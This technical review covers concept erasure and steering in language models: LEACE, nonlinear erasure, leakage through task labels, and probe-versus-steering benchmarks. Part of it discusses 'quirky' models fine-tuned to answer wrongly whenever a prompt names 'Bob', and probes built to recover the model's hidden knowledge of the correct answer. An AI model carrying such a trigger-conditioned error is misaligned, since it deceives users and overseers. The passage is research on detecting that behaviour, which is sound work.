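Equal class means protect only against linear predictors. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then trained a new two-layer neural network to recover each concept. On average, it was 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common class. The result varied by concept, and linear methods were already enough for sycophancy.

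Much of the remaining information lay in differences between the classes' covariances. Also removing the largest of these differences cut the excess accuracy to about 9 points. Avitan and colleagues then added a nonlinear method that repeatedly trains a probe and moves activations against it, but only along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. In 37 of 39 cases, accuracy on a second concept that the edit should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender, fell by no more than 3 points. The method brought the average excess across those 37 cases close to zero. d_model, a group that trains AI agents for interpretability research, reports that its agents also invented methods that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally small edits.

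A guarantee against all nonlinear predictors is harder to obtain. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that such erasure is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, unless it also destroys other information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham train one network to compress an activation into a code and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. They prove that if the code is independent of the concept and the rebuilding is perfect, the code keeps everything except the concept. They do not show that training meets these two conditions, and the proof also assumes that the concept is independent of the remaining information.

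Even linear predictors can recover an erased concept if they also know something else about the input. Suppose that 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one. If an activation is 1 unit higher for patients with a collapsed lung, that alone makes it average 0.6 units higher in patients with tubes. To hide the tube from linear predictors, an eraser must cancel this gap. If it keeps the 1-unit signal for the diagnosis in both groups, it must make the activation 0.6 units lower for patients with tubes than for other patients with the same diagnosis. A linear predictor that is also given the diagnosis can use that difference to detect the tube.

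He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the two labels are associated and the edited data keep a linear signal for the diagnosis. They tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Classifiers given the diagnosis still detected chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The AUROC of a linear probe for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

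He and colleagues then changed the target so that LEACE removed the mean difference separately within each diagnosis. This restored the diagnostic probe's AUROC to 0.865. Detection of chest tubes stayed almost unchanged at 0.767 because the remaining leakage was mostly nonlinear. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise found that low linear leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage once the task label is known.

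Sampling error weakens the linear guarantee too. In tests on photographs of faces, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the image model. Nonlinear probes reached AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903.

Even if the edited activation were completely independent of the concept, the concept could still be recoverable from the activation and the task label together. For example, if the task label and the concept are independent fair coin flips, and the edited activation records only whether they match, then the activation alone gives no information about the concept, but combined with the task label it determines the concept exactly.

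## What later experiments showed about simple and elaborate methods

Belrose's argument implies that a probe that classifies activations more accurately is not necessarily a better steering vector, and that anyone who steers along a direction other than δ needs a reason to believe that it suits the model's readout better. The post contains no experiments that test either point. It also doesn't explain why δ sometimes works well as a probe on new kinds of input, because the theorems cover only the effect of adding a vector.

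### Probing models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and Belrose tested δ as a probe on "quirky" language models, which they fine-tuned to answer correctly if the prompt named "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it named "Bob". In the addition task, the error is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56. The latest version of their paper covers 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks.

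In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with "Alice" in the prompt. They then applied the probes to the hardest quarter with "Bob" in the prompt and compared the scores with the correct answers. A probe does well only if it picks up the model's knowledge of the right answer rather than the answer the model is about to give.

The mean difference was clearly ahead in the December 2023 version, but that ranking does not hold in the latest version, which measures how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling a probe closes. The floor is an average AUROC of .53, for probes trained on the erroneous labels, and the ceiling is .87, for probes trained and tested with "Alice" in the prompt.

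| Probe | AUROC, December 2023 | Share of the gap closed, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | .81 | 69% |
| Logistic regression | .74 | 68% |
| Discriminant analysis | .73 | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search | .71 | 54% |

In the new figures, the mean difference and logistic regression both have an AUROC of about .76. The best result overall was 75%, from logistic regression given two activations per question, one for each possible answer. The mean difference reached 72% with the same input.

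Which probe does better also depends on what changes between training and testing. The mean difference did better when the probes were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, while logistic regression did better when they were trained on "Alice" and tested on "Bob" (81% against 76%). With Mistral 7B and varied prompts that all ended in the same question, the mean difference scored 78% and logistic regression 57%. When Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, logistic regression scored 63% and the mean difference 57%.

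Mallen and Belrose suggest that the theorems may help explain why δ transfers well, because features that cause a model's output may be more stable under new conditions. A simpler explanation is that the discriminant direction depends on correlations that may change. In the two-dimensional example, reversing the correlation between the two coordinates lowers the accuracy of a probe along the discriminant direction from 84% to 67%, while a probe along δ stays at 76%.

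They also intervened on the models, reflecting each activation through the plane perpendicular to a probe's unit direction w:

x′ = x − 2[w·(x − μ)]w.

Reflecting along δ changed the models' answers much more than reflecting along the weights of logistic regression or discriminant analysis. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where δ transferred best as a probe. In early layers, reflecting along any probe's direction made the answers close to random.

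Theorem 1 also determines what a reflection does to class averages, even though a reflection is not a fixed additive step. The reflection turns the mean difference δ into δ − 2(w·δ)w. If w points along δ, the result is −δ, so the gap between the two classes' average scores reverses for every admissible readout. In the two-dimensional example, reflecting along the discriminant direction turns δ from (2, 0) into (0, 2), which doubles the gap for the readout with weights (1, 2).

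### Two benchmarks of steering directions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, cite Belrose's post when they introduce the mean difference, but a regularised probe did better in their tests. They used 29 grammatical tasks built from pairs of sentences, such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". For each direction, they took the activation x from one sentence and replaced its component along that direction with the component from the other sentence's activation s:

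x′ = x + [a·(s − x)]a,

where a is a unit vector. The effect is the resulting change in the log-odds of the two continuations. To find out how much of it reflected the model's grammar, they repeated the test with the arbitrary continuations "dog" and "give" and subtracted that effect. The results below are for Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they tested.

| Direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
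|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's output | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Regularised probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Discriminant direction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's lead over δ is compatible with Theorem 3. Going from one class to the other, this edit changes a linear readout β by (δ·a)(β·a) on average. This change equals β·δ if a points along either δ or β, but it is larger if a lies halfway between them. With δ = (2, 0) and β = (1, −1), the halfway direction gives 2.41 instead of 2. Tilting δ towards the model's readout therefore helps in this test, but a researcher who does not know β risks tilting it the wrong way.

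Regularisation was important to the probe's success. For the 70-million-parameter model, the probe's effect on the tuning examples rose from 1.72 without an L2 penalty to 2.70 with the best one. The mean difference scored 2.12 on the test examples. The benefit of regularisation fits the earlier result that L2-penalised probes become maximin if the readout must beat a constant guess by some margin. But Arora and colleagues chose the penalties by their effect on model outputs, and for larger models they reported the better of two settings, whereas the mean difference has no penalty to tune.

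The first row of the table shows distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until the edited model gives the desired answer. The method uses information about how the model responds, whereas Theorem 3 assumes that the researcher has none. This information also lets the method exploit the model. Much of its effect remained when the desired answers were "dog" and "give", and when that effect was subtracted, the method scored below both the probe and δ.

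In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 labelled training examples per concept. In the steering test, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

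| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | .929 | .894 |
| ReFT-r1 | .938 | .543 |
| Mean difference | .942 | .239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | .695 | .165 |
| Linear probe | .940 | .098 |

The mean difference and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features without labels, were not competitive on either task. Using labels to choose their features raised the detection AUROC to .917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to .157.

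Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely. Like distributed alignment search, it uses the model's output. Prompting did even better, but Theorem 3 does not cover it because prompting does not edit activations.

The training data may also have made δ less effective. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained each concept, while the Gemma model wrote those that did not. The difference between the class means therefore also reflects how the two models' writing differs, so part of a step along δ may change style instead of adding the concept.

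### Varying the direction at a fixed side effect

Comparing δ with one particular probe leaves open whether a direction between them would do better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole range in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their directions have the form

(Σ + κI)⁻¹δ,

the same family that follows from requiring a minimum margin for the readout. A large κ gives δ, and a small κ gives a direction close to the discriminant one. They measured κ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

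For truthfulness, they took the class means and covariance from true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They measured steering by how much the log-likelihood of the correct answer rose relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used positive and negative Yelp reviews and measured the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

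They compared all directions at the same side effect, so that no direction could appear more effective merely by disturbing the model more. They defined the side effect as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and fixed it at the level produced by a modest step along δ.

Probing worked best near κ = τ, where AUROCs were .96 to .98, compared with .60 to .89 at δ. Steering worked best with κ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to δ. The table shows steering effects as multiples of the effect of δ. Sadeghi and Becker used one set of examples to choose the best steering direction and another to measure its effect. The columns for matched texts come from a control experiment described below.

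| Concept | Model | κ = τ | κ = τ, matched texts | Best for steering | Best for steering, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

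For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of δ's effect, and no direction was clearly better than δ. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat δ by 27% to 56%. But in the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had fitted the sentiment probes on the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

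Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where even the direction at κ = τ then steered better than δ. The matching removed an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut δ's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, so the ratio of 1.87 mainly reflects a weaker δ. Even here, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for probing was.

A simple calculation accounts for much of the pattern. Suppose that the model responds only to the part of a step that lies along δ. A direction at an angle θ from δ then has an effect, relative to δ, of

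(its step length / δ's step length) × cos θ,

where both steps use up the same side-effect budget. At κ = τ the directions were 63 to 76 degrees from δ, but the budget allowed steps only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. The calculation therefore predicts a weak effect, and it put the peak of the steering curve in the right place in all six cases. It also predicts that some intermediate directions beat δ, because they disturb unrelated text less and so allow a longer step.

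For sentiment at κ = 100τ, this accounted for a gain of 12% in Llama and 19% in Qwen, while the measured gains were 29% and 51%. The rest must come from the part of the step perpendicular to δ. Theorem 3 allows for this, but a researcher cannot know in advance which perpendicular direction will help.

The separation between probing and steering held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The advantage of intermediate directions was less consistent. In layer 20 of Qwen, one of them had 2.4 times δ's effect on truthfulness, but δ's effect there was only a fifth as large as in layer 14. In layer 4 of Llama, δ slightly lowered the truthfulness score, although the best probe there had an AUROC of .89. If this decrease is more than noise, the later layers do not use the concept through a single admissible readout.

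δ is still the safest choice when steps are compared by side effect instead of length, because the new comparison changes only the length of each step and not the sign of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker's results concern the size of the effect, which Theorem 3 does not predict.

The gap between the probe's results and the mean difference's was smaller for a third concept, whether a model will fail to answer a factual question correctly. Steering along δ towards "unknown" made the models abstain on an extra 18% to 44% of the questions where their wrong answers varied between samples, compared with 1% to 9% for a random direction. The probe's direction did about as well as δ in Qwen and Gemma and somewhat worse in Llama.

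Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A mean difference transferred from Qwen pointed partly against Gemma's own (cosine −0.36), yet it still raised Gemma's abstention by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own. A direction that points partly against δ can work for a particular model, even though it would fail for some other admissible readout.

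For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. An exact, invertible map would preserve the sign guarantee. The maps used for the transfer were approximate and fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss.

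### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering that works on average can still backfire on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering with mean differences had inconsistent, negligible or counterproductive effects on some inputs. Reliability also varied between behaviours, and some did not respond to steering at all.

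A weak effect is consistent with the theorem, but a single linear readout could not produce opposite effects on different inputs. Either the readout depends on the input, or the step has side effects that also influence the answer. Theorem 3 does not cover such side effects.

The model's readout can depend on the input. Suppose that in half of a dataset, examples of a behaviour lie 3 units further along an axis than the other examples, and in the other half they lie 1 unit further back. If the two classes are equally common in each half, δ is +1 for the whole dataset. If the readout follows the local pattern in each half, a step along δ strengthens the behaviour in the first half and weakens it in the second.

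Braun looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and activations for answers that did not. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along δ. In the mixed dataset above, the individual differences would point in opposite directions, so a researcher could notice the problem before steering.

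Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Such a representation would violate the theorem's assumption of a linear readout. The evidence is indirect, because noisy activations could also make the individual differences point in different directions and the classes overlap, even with a linear readout.

Braun computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall. Each type of prompt produces its own class means, and Theorem 3 does not determine which of the mean differences to use.
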